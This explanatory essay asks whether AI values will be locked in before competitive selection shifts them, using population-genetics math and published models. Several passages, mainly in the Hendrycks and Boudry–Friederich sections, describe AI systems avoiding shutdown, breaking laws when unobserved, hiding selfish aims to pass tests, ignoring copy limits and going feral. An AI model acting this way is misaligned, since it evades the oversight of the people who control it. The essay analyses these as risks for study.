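# How fast AI values could be locked in, and how fast selection could change them

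## The two processes and why their speeds matter

Transformative AI is AI that can do nearly all the work humans do, and can therefore change the economy and the balance of power within years or decades. Once such systems exist, two processes could determine which values shape the long-run future. The earliest systems, or their owners, might fix their goals and institutions so firmly that nobody later changes them. Or the systems might copy themselves, vary and compete for resources. Natural selection would then act on them much as it acts on organisms, and the values that spread best would prevail.

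Some people who expect selection to prevail conclude that aligning the first advanced systems (giving them the values their makers intend) is futile. They argue that even if the makers succeed and almost every early system cares about human welfare, those systems will devote some computing power to people instead of to building more systems. A few systems, through some error or because somebody wanted them that way, will use everything for expansion. These will leave more copies, which inherit the same priorities, and the difference will compound. Nothing in this scenario stops the process, so the systems that care about people shrink towards a negligible share, and alignment has only delayed this outcome.

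The usual reply accepts nearly all of this but denies that selection will have enough time. Digital copying can preserve a system's goals without error, and a group of systems with a commanding lead could prevent anyone from building rivals. If that happens while systems with the intended values still hold most of the power, the expansionists can no longer outcompete them. So the two camps can agree about how selection works, and even about what a dominant power could do, and still expect opposite futures, because they disagree about whether values will be locked in before selection changes them.

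### Values, drift and lock-in

Values are the ultimate aims of an agent or institution, and strategies are the ways it pursues them. Two AI systems with different values may share a strategy. For example, both may buy up power stations, one to run hospitals on the electricity and the other to own as much as possible. The futility argument holds only if different aims lead to different rates of growth. If both systems expand equally fast, selection can't favor either one's values, however fierce the competition.

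Values can also change without competition, through copying errors, learning or chance. In this random drift, the values that spread have no advantage. Selective value drift happens when agents with some values copy themselves, grow or survive more than agents with other values. Accurate copying suppresses random drift, but it doesn't prevent selection among agents that already differ (biologists call such differences standing variation). It may even help selection, since an advantage compounds only if offspring inherit it.

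The natural unit of time for selection is the replication generation, one round in which newly made agents, inheriting traits from earlier ones, replace or add to a substantial share of the population. The length of a generation has little to do with how fast the agents think. A system that reasons a thousand times faster than a person still has a ten-year generation if it runs for ten years before anyone builds its successor. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and put its current length at three months to a year, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one.

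*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a long analysis from the research organisation Forethought, defines lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. An important feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if how it will turn out is notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are roughly those that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction qualifies, as would many independent groups leaving for space in different directions if nobody could ever coordinate them again.

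Global value lock-in matters most for the dispute. Powerful actors might end up with any of many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Lock-in can happen without anyone intending it, and it need not be permanent. The Forethought paper counts an episode as lock-in if it lasts millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

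Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines lock-in more simply, as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This definition needs to specify for whom change is impossible, which is awkward when the only beings with the power to make a change were designed to dislike it. The probability-based definition avoids this problem, but it doesn't distinguish between a rash decision that freezes one person's current opinions and a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its views.

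### Five claims about the long-run future

The Forethought paper sets out five things one might believe about what will happen to intelligent life:

- A: humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- B: Darwinian pressures will carry intelligent life across the stars and quickly push it towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- C: moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
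- D: the future stays open, and at no point could anyone predict what intelligent beings will do over the following thousand years.
- E: people could stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, so the long run depends on what happens early.

Under A, B and C, the outcome is already more or less determined. Under D, it will never be determined. E is the only one under which the outcome is undetermined now but liable to become determined fairly soon. The dispute over futility is between B, where selection determines the outcome, and E, where early events do.

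These positions are partly compatible, though, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's defence of E is mostly a claim about feasibility. They argue that, given AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, it would be possible to build institutions that hold to almost any set of values for millions of years. They say much less about whether anyone will. They think D is unlikely, but they grant that someone could reasonably argue that B is the probable outcome even though lock-in is possible. B comes true if selection runs for long enough before anybody locks values in. In a mixed case, competition runs for a while and a survivor then locks in whatever values it has left.

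Both camps make arguments about what will happen eventually. The selection camp argues that a small advantage always adds up, given enough time. The Forethought paper similarly argues that if society has a fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, it will enter one given enough time. If that probability were 1%, for example, the chance of having entered one would pass 50% after about 70 years. Choosing between the two arguments requires estimates of how fast each process happens.

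Two complications affect what "before lock-in" means. First, stability might arrive gradually, with no sharp moment at which values become fixed. A dominant group could invest enough to expect a few secure decades, then use those decades to secure a few centuries, and so on. Second, selection might stop having much effect on values well before that process ends. The Forethought paper argues that value-dependent advantages matter when competing coalitions start out roughly equal. Once one coalition is far ahead and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, it seems implausible that a new technology would favour some powerless group's values strongly enough to overturn the lead. This argument applies only if some coalition gets that far ahead.

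### From Butler to Bostrom and after

This worry predates the technology. Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863. In 1991, Farmer and Belin argued that self-reproducing artificial life-forms could evolve beyond human control, and that people should therefore act early to shape their evolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument much more fully in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which he had circulated in draft in May 2001.

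Bostrom imagined uploads, human minds running on computers. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules because doing so is profitable, until a rich and intricate economy contains nobody conscious. In another, the workers stay conscious, but competition has eliminated humour, love, play and most of what people do for its own sake. He called agents that keep these things eudaemonic, and asked whether they could compete successfully with agents that devote everything to multiplying. The eudaemonic agents might lose by dying out or by surviving as an ever smaller fraction of the population.

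He thought that error-correcting codes could make mutation during copying negligible, but that this would not save the eudaemonic agents. New variants could still come from recombining modules, enhancement and ordinary learning. The original population would also include people willing to copy themselves freely and give up leisure for the sake of fitness, and selection could act on them immediately. He saw a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, as the lasting remedy. Any lesser power that protected eudaemonic life in ways that reduced its productivity would fall behind rivals that did not.

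Bostrom warned that the "long run" might be quite short, since a population of uploads could double in days or less. He added that agents who foresee that they will lose may abandon their eudaemonic pursuits in advance, so values could change sooner than a count of generations would suggest. But he did not estimate how large the fitness-maximisers' advantage would be, and if everyone breeds equally fast, rapid breeding does not change a population's values. He argued against being confident that evolution leads somewhere good, but he did not predict the outcome, and his conclusions hold only if the bad scenarios are the default. The colonisation race he mentions in passing, in which expansionists reach unclaimed resources first, comes from an unpublished 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson.

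More recent writers' views often depend on how many powerful AIs they imagine. In a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, Beren Millidge contrasted two scenarios. In the first, one AI overtakes all others, and its initial alignment decides everything. In the second, perhaps trillions of AIs compete, and competition might remove their initial alignment. Millidge doubts that it would remove all values, since competition also rewards cooperation.

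Hanson now argues in *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* (2026) that values drift in both humans and AIs, because both kinds of mind spread their values over many parts, and those parts change as the world does. He thinks only values shut in an isolated "lockbox" would be safe from drift. He expects many decades to pass before AI might dominate the world, and in the meantime he worries about drift in human culture. A reader who replied to the essay agrees about the mechanism and shares the worry about culture, but expects AI to disempower people too soon for ordinary cultural drift to matter much.

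### Why "selection never stops" does not give a date

Suppose 99% of AI systems in a population care about people and 1% care only about expansion, and the expansionists leave 1% more descendants in each generation. Population geneticists would call this a selection coefficient (*s*) of 0.01. After 50 generations, the expansionists make up 1.6% of the population, and they need about 460 generations to make up half. Selection is equally strong throughout, but an observer at generation 50 would hardly notice it. With a 10% advantage, the expansionists make up half the population after about 48 generations.

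The length of a generation matters just as much. If the advantage is still 1% and somebody locks in the existing mix of values after thirty years, the expansionists' share will have reached 1.3% if a generation lasts a year, but more than 99.99% if it lasts a week. Selection continues until the lock-in in both cases, so comparing the two processes requires knowing the size of the advantage, the starting frequency of the favoured type, the length of a generation and the time until lock-in.

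It also needs the fidelity of copying, which was assumed to be perfect in the example. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates a population where copying is far from perfect. Agents driven by a large language model grow hops or barley, trade with one another to make beer, and split the beer between giving it to humans and buying more farms. Each agent follows a short written constitution, which it revises after every round based on the results. When all the agents start with an instruction to return at least half the beer to humans, the altruism disappears quickly. Constitutions that also refuse trade with selfish partners last longer. But agents that revise their constitutions to be more productive can weaken the principles that benefit humans even before any agent outgrows another. Because the simulation combines selection with this kind of revision, its pace is a poor guide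 to a population that copies its goals exactly.

Deliberate revision can be faster than selection. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao compare how many generations three mechanisms need to reach a demanding target. Agents that search for better behaviour themselves need the fewest on average, followed by populations that learn, then populations that rely on selection alone. This ranking holds when learning is fast enough relative to selection. However, this comparison is about behaviour, and an agent might adopt a winning strategy while keeping its old values.

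Lo and Zhao's paper on coevolution models a case in which humans first establish alignment by deciding which AI systems may replicate, and this control then ends. If aligned systems give up 5% of their resources to serve humans and get nothing special in return, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems falls to about 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 0.077, of its starting value over 50 AI generations, which fit within one human generation. If the aligned systems had started with a lead of 99 to 1, they would still make up 88% of the population after this thirteenfold drop, and 37% after a second human generation at the same rate.

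The slow number comes from simulations with 101 types of system, ranging from fully self-directed to fully aligned, in which human help continues to favour some alignment. In the three cases Lo and Zhao ran, selection was moving the average aligned share towards 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, but after 50 generations it was still at least 0.87 in every case. The median time to come within 0.05 of those values was between 600 and 2,200 generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at the half-year generations the simulations assume. Uploads that replaced themselves daily would go through the same number of generations in about twenty months to six years. Lo and Zhao also prove that the starting mix doesn't affect where a population with this continuing human help ends up, as long as the favoured type is present. This is the part of the futility argument that holds in their model. The parameters are illustrative,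 and Lo and Zhao warn against treating the model's thresholds as forecasts.

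## How many generations selection needs

Population geneticists worked out the math of selection for plants, animals and microbes, but it applies to anything that copies itself with inherited differences. The number of generations until one type outnumbers the rest depends on that type's advantage and its starting share of the population. It ranges from about three to more than ten thousand, mostly because of differences in the size of the advantage.

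### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory late in life, found a way to split any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the result as:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is any trait with a numerical value, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from parents to offspring. Relative fitness, *w*, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The selection term, the covariance Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term, the transmission term, is the average difference between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

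Suppose a third of the AI systems in a population spend 60% of their income on making copies, a third spend 70% and a third spend 80%. They leave 6, 7 and 8 copies each, respectively, and the copies inherit their parents' spending habits exactly. The average is 70% among the parents and 70.95% among the copies, because the biggest spenders have more copies. The selection term is 0.95 percentage points and the transmission term is zero. Now suppose developers retrain every new copy to spend two percentage points less than its parent did. Selection still adds 0.95 points but transmission subtracts 2, so the population becomes about one point less expansionist on average, even though the most expansionist systems still leave the most copies.

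*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, draws two lessons from the selection term. First, only relative fitness counts. A gene that leads its bearers to save their whole species from extinction becomes no more common, because every member benefits equally. Second, selection depends on covariance, not correlation. If the systems in the example spent 69%, 70% and 71%, and left 6.9, 7 and 7.1 copies, spending would still predict reproduction perfectly, but average spending would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points, a hundredth of the previous figure. Making a population more uniform therefore slows selection sharply, even if the remaining differences still affect growth.

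The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for every population but doesn't predict what will happen in any particular one. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that somebody who doesn't know the game needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation is valuable as a general definition of selection. The critics are right, though, that it is of limited use for a question about speed. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) notes that the abstract equation doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. It describes one generation, and projecting further requires assumptions about how fitness and inheritance behave in the next.

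### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders use a simpler formula, R = h²S. The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their whole generation. The heritability, *h²*, is the fraction of that difference passed on to the offspring. The response, *R*, is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next.

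The LibreTexts chapter *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* describes a corn-breeding experiment in Illinois. In 1897 the corn had an average oil content of 4.78%. The breeders chose 24 plants averaging 5.2%, and the offspring of these plants averaged 5.1%. So the chosen plants exceeded the original average by 0.42 points (*S*), their offspring exceeded it by 0.32 points (*R*), and the heritability was 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. The remaining quarter of the parents' advantage came from things they couldn't pass on, such as good soil.

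*S* is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, so the breeder's equation is the selection term of the Price equation multiplied by the fraction that offspring inherit. This fraction is close to 1 for a program that copies its own files exactly. It could be much lower when an AI developer trains each new model from scratch and hopes it will turn out like the last one.

If *S* and *h²* stay constant, the total change after *n* generations is *n* times *h²S*. Between 1896 and 2004, the Illinois breeders raised the average oil content of their high-oil line from 4.7% to 22.1%, well beyond the original range. That is about 0.16 percentage points a year, half the response of the early generation above. The line changed this fast because the breeders allowed only the most extreme plants to reproduce. AI developers who keep only a few of their best models select in much the same way.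 Selection is far weaker in competition where the better type leaves 1% more descendants.

### The time a rare type takes to reach half the population

The simplest way to follow selection over many generations is to divide the population into two types and assume that offspring always belong to their parent's type. ICTS's *Population Genetics Course* derives the rule for organisms with a single set of genes. Let *q* be the share of the favoured type, *p* the share of the other type, and *s* the selection coefficient. In the next generation the favoured share is q(1 + s)/(1 + sq), and the other share is p/(1 + sq). Dividing one by the other removes the awkward denominator:

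q′/p′ = (1 + s) × q/p

The ratio q/p is the odds of the favoured type, and each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s. After *n* generations they have grown by a factor of (1 + s)<sup>n</sup>. Taking logarithms gives the number of generations needed to get from any starting odds to any final odds:

generations = ln(final odds / starting odds) / ln(1 + s)

When a type makes up half the population its odds are 1. A type with a frequency of one in a million starts with odds of almost exactly one in a million, so the odds must grow by a factor of a million, and ln(1,000,000) is 13.8. With a 10% advantage, ln(1.1) is 0.0953, and 13.8 divided by 0.0953 is 145. The same calculation for other cases gives these numbers of generations:

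| Starting share | s = 0.1% | s = 1% | s = 10% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 13,800 | 1,390 | 145 | 20 |
| 1% | 4,600 | 460 | 48 | 7 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 220 | 23 | 3 |

The last row is a case of standing variation, in which a tenth of the early AI systems already care only about expansion. Raising the starting share 100,000-fold, from one in a million to 10%, shortens the takeover by a factor of only about six, because the takeover time depends on the logarithm of the starting share. Raising the advantage *s* from 1% to 10% shortens it nearly tenfold. Estimates of how fast selection will be are therefore more sensitive to errors in *s* than to errors in the initial number of expansionists.

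A favoured type is also rare for most of its rise. Barton (2016), in lecture notes on population genetics, plots the odds on a logarithmic scale, where they rise in a straight line with a slope of *s*. The share itself seems to barely change for a long time and then rises quickly. At a 1% advantage, a type that starts at one in a million takes about 930 generations to reach 1% of the population, another 240 to reach 10%, and another 220 to reach half. For the first two-thirds of that time, a survey of a hundred randomly chosen systems would probably include none of the favoured type.

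The formula assumes a constant advantage. An advantage that depends on being rare, such as one gained by exploiting trusting partners while they are still common, shrinks as the type spreads. If other systems respond to the advantage, for example by refusing to trade with known expansionists, it may shrink much sooner. If an advantage grows with numbers, perhaps because bigger coalitions win more fights, the later stages go faster than in the table.

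### New mutants and the figure of 768 generations

Yudkowsky's best-known estimate, from the companion essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), is that a gene that gives its bearers 3% more children takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. He uses the formula 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, where *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the gene's reproductive advantage, so the calculation is 2 ln(100,000)/0.03. With the same advantage, a population of 500,000 takes 875 generations. With a 1% advantage, a population of one million takes 2,763.

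This is nearly the same calculation as the one behind the table. A new mutation starts as a single copy, with odds of about 1 to *N*, and has almost finished spreading when a single non-bearer remains, with odds of about *N* to 1. The logarithm of the odds must rise by ln(N) to reach the halfway point and by ln(N) again to reach the end, which is where the 2 comes from. (For small advantages, ln(1 + s) is close to *s*.) So the gene reaches half the population in about half of the 768 generations. The halfway point probably matters more in a dispute about who controls the future, since an expansionist majority might not need to wait for the last few dissenters to disappear.

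Both formulas leave out the chance that a new mutation disappears, which is the most likely outcome. Its only carrier may die young or have no children. Yudkowsky puts the chance that a mutation survives and spreads at roughly 2s, so one with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance. He adds that with a population of a million and one copying error per 100 million DNA bases, a lost mutation might take a hundred generations to occur again. On those figures, the mutation would have to occur about 17 times before it spread. That would take some 1,700 generations, which is longer than the spread itself.

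Standing variation matters most here. If a hundred systems already share a trait with a 3% advantage, and each system's line independently has a 6% chance of lasting, the chance that all hundred lines die out is about 0.2%. Even with a 1% advantage, that chance is only 13%.

Adaptations with several interdependent parts take far longer. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to those who also have gene A. If 1% of the population has A, B helps only 1% of its carriers, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is about 0.1%. In practice, A has to become common before B can start to spread. Yudkowsky estimates that each step takes a thousand generations, and contrasts this with a programmer who designs a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

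He also notes that genes spread only through their own reproduction. In a market economy, a business that earns 20% a year can attract outside capital, and imitators set up similar businesses. If investors or customers can move computing power to whichever AI system performs best, that system's share may grow much faster than it could by reinvesting its own earnings. In the formula, *s* might then be 100% or more per generation, although the investors would care about the system's values only so far as they affected its performance.

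### Seven conditions for cumulative selection

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* is a reply to Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely. Metzger thought that limited resources and several competitors able to pass on their characteristics were enough to create selection pressure. Yudkowsky's answer was to ask how much pressure. He listed seven conditions which, taken together, produce enough cumulative selection to build complex adaptations:

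1. There are entities that replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their reproduction varies substantially.
4. The characteristics and the reproduction stay correlated.
5. Offspring inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
6. New individuals frequently make up a significant part of the breeding population.
7. All of this remains true through many iterations.

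Lists of the conditions for natural selection are usually shorter than Yudkowsky's. They typically have three or four conditions, and the core ones are variation, heredity and differences in fitness (Godfrey-Smith 2007, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*). Those three are enough for selection to occur. Yudkowsky's additional conditions concern how strong selection is and how long it lasts, and these are the ones that matter for whether selection could change AI values before they are locked in.

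Corporations illustrate why selection needs reliable inheritance. They compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new firms, but much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into the new firms. If a firm's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection can accumulate over about four generations at most, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky compares this to short-lived stars disappearing from the night sky. The remaining stars last longer, but new stars don't inherit the traits that made them last. He attributes the complicated features of successful firms mainly to the intelligence of the people who designed them.

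AI systems could satisfy the inheritance condition far better than corporations, since they can copy their files exactly. But they could also fail it in a new way, by designing their own successors, which might have little in common with them after a single generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models such systems. Each program has some probability of producing each possible successor, and people decide how much computing power the successors get. Fitness isn't guaranteed to rise. A program might design a slightly worse successor, which designs an even worse one, and if there are no rival lineages to replace them, the population deteriorates indefinitely. This means the transmission term in Price's equation can outweigh the selection term.

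Harris therefore replaces a program's immediate success with the long-run average growth of its whole line of descent. A system that leaves more copies today might still lose if its successors are bad at designing successors. If one group of lineages eventually grows by a factor of at least 2.2 per generation and all the others by at most 2, the odds between them grow by at least 10% per generation, as in the table. But this result doesn't limit how long the early, irregular period lasts. Harris proves that the population's fitness approaches the highest reachable value if he also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of faithful copies. He doesn't derive how many generations this takes.

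The formulas keep *s* constant, which assumes that characteristics and reproduction stay correlated. But LibreTexts reports that selection on the medium ground finches of Daphne Major, in the Galápagos, reversed direction a number of times over the several decades that biologists measured it. Evolution over long periods is also usually much slower than the fastest short bursts. Dog whelks in St Andrews, New Brunswick, thickened the lips of their shells by about 50% in 25 years after a shell-crushing crab arrived. The ancestors of *Triceratops* took about 7.5 million years to grow from roughly 6 feet long to between 26 and 30. Per year, the whelks changed many thousands of times faster. So one shouldn't assume that an advantage AI systems have for a few months of a boom will compound over centuries.

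### How growth runs out of generations

Yudkowsky's condition about frequent births comes from how he counts generations, which is by adding up the newly created share of the population over time. If owners replace a tenth of a fixed-size population of systems each year, one generation takes ten years, and if they replace none, no generations pass.

Yudkowsky applies this to self-copying nanomachines. In his example, a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a variant that needs one fewer carbon atom takes 999.99999 seconds. The advantage is tiny, but the machines copy themselves so quickly that the variant's odds would double in about 3,200 years if copying continued at that pace. Yudkowsky argues that it can't, because the machines will soon have used all the matter within reach, and each new one will then need the remains of an old one. If the machines are made of diamond and hardly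 ever break, he suggests, less than one more generation might pass between the time they consume the Earth and the time the Sun dies.

The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a population of machines weighs 1 kg at first and doubles in mass each generation until it weighs as much as Jupiter, about 1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> kg. That takes only about 90 doublings. Over 90 generations a 1% advantage multiplies the odds of the favoured type by 1.01<sup>90</sup>, or about 2.4, and a 10% advantage multiplies them by 1.1<sup>90</sup>, or about 5,300. The effect on the final population depends heavily on the starting share:

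| Starting share | Final share, s = 1% | Final share, s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 98% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |

(The faster type uses up the matter slightly sooner than the slower one would, so the figures for a 10% advantage are a little too high.)

With a 1% advantage, growth ends long before the expansionists can take over, even if they start with a tenth of the population. Much more matter would hardly help them. The ordinary matter in the visible universe weighs roughly 10<sup>53</sup> kg, and reaching that from 1 kg takes about 176 doublings, over which a 1% advantage multiplies the odds by less than 6. A type that starts at one in a million would need 1,390 doublings to take over. Starting the calculation from 1 kg also favours selection, because it allows more doublings than a larger starting mass would. An economy that already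 contained a billion tonnes of machinery would be only about 51 doublings from Jupiter's mass, over which a 1% advantage would multiply the odds by 1.7 and a 10% advantage by about 130.

So the resource limit is a strong argument against slow selection during growth, but it doesn't apply when a type that is already fairly common has a large advantage. It also doesn't apply once new systems replace old ones. Yudkowsky accepts this, since he says that selection in a full world needs a substantial fraction of the population to die repeatedly to free up resources. That can happen only if the owners of territory and computers can be made to give them up, which depends partly on how well they can defend them.

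AI systems have another way past the limit. They are software, so an operator can delete one program and run another on the same chips, whereas a nanomachine's behaviour may be built into its structure. One reader of the essay made a similar point about nanomachines, and worried more about rogue evolution in their software than in their hardware, because software can copy itself quickly, accurately and many times. A population of programs could go through a thousand generations without using more matter. The number of generations would then depend on how often people, or the systems themselves, replace the running programs.

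### One round of selection on an existing type

Another reader accepted that the seven conditions may be necessary for evolving complex structures but objected that selection can have enormous practical effects without producing any. In the reader's first example, engineers build nanomachines that replicate until a separate circuit switches replication off. An error disables the circuit in one machine, and its offspring inherit the fault. The faulty machines keep multiplying after all the others have stopped, and they could consume everything in reach even though they have lost a part and gained no sophisticated new ability. The second example was Hanson's colonists. Those who use up resources to spread as fast as possible might be very rare at the start and gain little complexity, yet eventually dominate the frontier.

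This reply seems right, and it makes the essay a much weaker objection to the futility argument, which never required evolution to invent anything. Yudkowsky's own account of corporations supports the reply. If intelligent designers supply the complicated strategies, selection only has to choose among them, which takes far fewer generations than building them. The relevant estimates are then those for a single takeover, not a thousand generations per part.

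In the broken circuit example, though, selection is fast because the normal machines have stopped copying while the faulty ones double, which gives the faulty type an advantage of 100% per generation. It can go from one in a million to half the population in 20 generations, and from one in a trillion in 40. AI systems that spend part of their income on human welfare still grow. If this spending reduces their growth by 1% per generation, an expansionist type that starts at one in a million needs 1,390 generations to reach half the population, even though the change takes only one step.

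The advantage could approach 100% if most AI systems obeyed a strict limit on how many copies they may make. A developer or government might impose such a limit to control growth. Systems that ignored it could double while the others obeyed and their numbers stayed constant, so an unenforced limit would give expansionist systems a far larger advantage than their rivals' generosity alone would.

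## Whether competition favours certain values or only certain strategies

The takeover times calculated so far all start from an assumed advantage, *s*. An AI system's values can affect *s* only through its behaviour, such as how much it spends on things other than growth or which tactics it refuses to use.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development already meets the three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, and users and rival developers adopt some more than others. New systems also resemble old ones, because developers copy code, adapt existing models and reuse training data even when they start from scratch. Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

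Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects not to be caught, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Or suppose one agent is easy to switch off, while another is so embedded in a firm's operations that removing it would be disruptive. The second is more likely to be running a year later. Competing firms and governments also have reason to let the best-performing systems make more decisions, and to check them less as months pass without trouble.

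Most of the traits in this argument are strategies, though. An AI that wants to cure malaria can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has as much reason to make itself hard to remove as an AI that wants to own everything. Selection could therefore make self-preservation and deception widespread while leaving the population's ultimate aims much as they were. The lawbreaking example is different if the first agent respects the law for its own sake. That agent can't adopt the winning strategy without giving up something it values, so selection would act on values too.

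### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the three conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian populations, copying is accurate but imperfect, and offspring differ only slightly from their parents and inherit traits from them alone. AI developers, however, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Above all, they have some idea of what they want and which changes will produce it. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more such foresight directs evolution, the less Darwinian it becomes.

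Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. This breeding met the minimal definition of natural selection, but it produced the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction is decisive for predicting which traits will spread. In the selection formula, a breeder who removes every dog that bites gives biting an *s* close to −100%, however well biting dogs would do in the wild.

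Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. A harder question is whether the people selecting AI systems can act on their preferences while competing with one another. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer despite commercial competition. Passengers cared about safety, regulators demanded it, and poor security could badly hurt an airline. The costs of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

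These examples are reasonable, but everyone can see a plane crash, whereas customers can punish an AI company for selling a system with dangerous aims only if they can recognise those aims. Boudry and Friederich consider whether a selfish AI might understand how people were selecting it and hide its motives. They answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that the deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

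This answer works better against the claim that selection will create selfish AI than against the claim that selection will spread it. If a few systems acquire selfish aims by accident during training and conceal them well, they can pass the breeders' tests and multiply along with the other systems. Selection would then be acting on standing variation, so the selfish aims wouldn't need to build up gradually.

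Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, they expect selfish and domineering systems to evolve and gravely endanger people. They think intelligent systems might still plan their own evolution instead of being shaped by blind selection. This might keep selection from producing aims that no system chose, but these systems could still compete with one another, and some of their plans might favour faster growth.

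### A market with imperfect information

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), models a market in which buyers would prefer aligned machines but can't identify them perfectly. Firms use hardware and electricity to produce consumer goods or new hardware. Each unit of hardware lasts for one round, and its software determines how its output is divided between the two. A machine of type *h* devotes the first *h* units of its output to copies of itself and the rest to consumer goods. People control the electricity, so they can unplug any machine.

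The efficient type has *h* = 1, which means it replaces itself exactly once and devotes everything else to consumers. Suppose a small copying error produces a few machines with *h* = 1.05. If firms supply them with the usual amount of electricity, these machines give consumers less and so leave 5% more descendants per round than the efficient machines.

Ely and Szentes first assume that buyers know the exact type of every machine. Machines that make too many copies can then have a price of zero. Their copies are worthless, so a firm that owns one of these machines would lose money by running it long enough to make more than one copy. The firm therefore supplies less electricity, and the type doesn't spread. But if all types sell for the same price even though buyers can tell them apart, firms have no reason to supply less electricity, and the machines that make too many copies still take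 over.

At the other extreme, buyers know nothing about a machine's type, so every machine sells for the same price and receives the same electricity. Any type with *h* above 1 can then displace the efficient type. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

The main result of the paper concerns the cases in between. Buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus a random error of at most *a* in either direction. An efficient machine never gives a reading above 1 + *a*, so a higher reading exposes an overproducer. Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the invaders, which is that everybody scraps all the copies made by an exposed machine. The invading type then grows each round by a factor of at least

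*h* × (probability that the reading stays at or below 1 + *a*)

When *h* is only slightly above 1, exposure requires an error very close to the maximum. Such errors are rare, so the chance of exposure shrinks faster than the reproductive advantage. Some small deviation can therefore always invade, however accurate the monitoring, and the only stable outcome is again zero consumption.

The speed of a takeover depends on the size of this advantage, which can be calculated from the model. Suppose errors never exceed 0.1, and their likelihood falls linearly from a peak at zero to nothing at 0.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then exposes itself 0.5% of the time, so its type grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005. This is roughly the best that any invader can do. A machine that makes 1.05 copies exposes itself 12.5% of the time, and its type dies out. With an advantage of 0.5%, an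 invader that starts with 1% of the population needs about 930 generations to reach half. If errors never exceed 0.01, the best possible advantage drops to about 0.005%, and the takeover needs about 92,000 generations.

Making monitoring ten times as accurate therefore slows the invasion about a hundredfold. Each invasion also moves the economy only a small step, so reaching zero consumption would presumably take many invasions. Ely and Szentes prove where their economy can settle, but they don't estimate how long it takes to get there. With good monitoring, somebody might lock in the existing values long before then. The proof also requires the largest errors to be rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would expose itself 5% of the time, and scrapping its copies would be enough to stop it from spreading.

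The machines in this model are also too simple to adapt. An efficient machine keeps making exactly one copy of itself even as its rivals take over the economy. A more capable system that cared about consumers might notice this and make more copies too, at least until the danger had passed.

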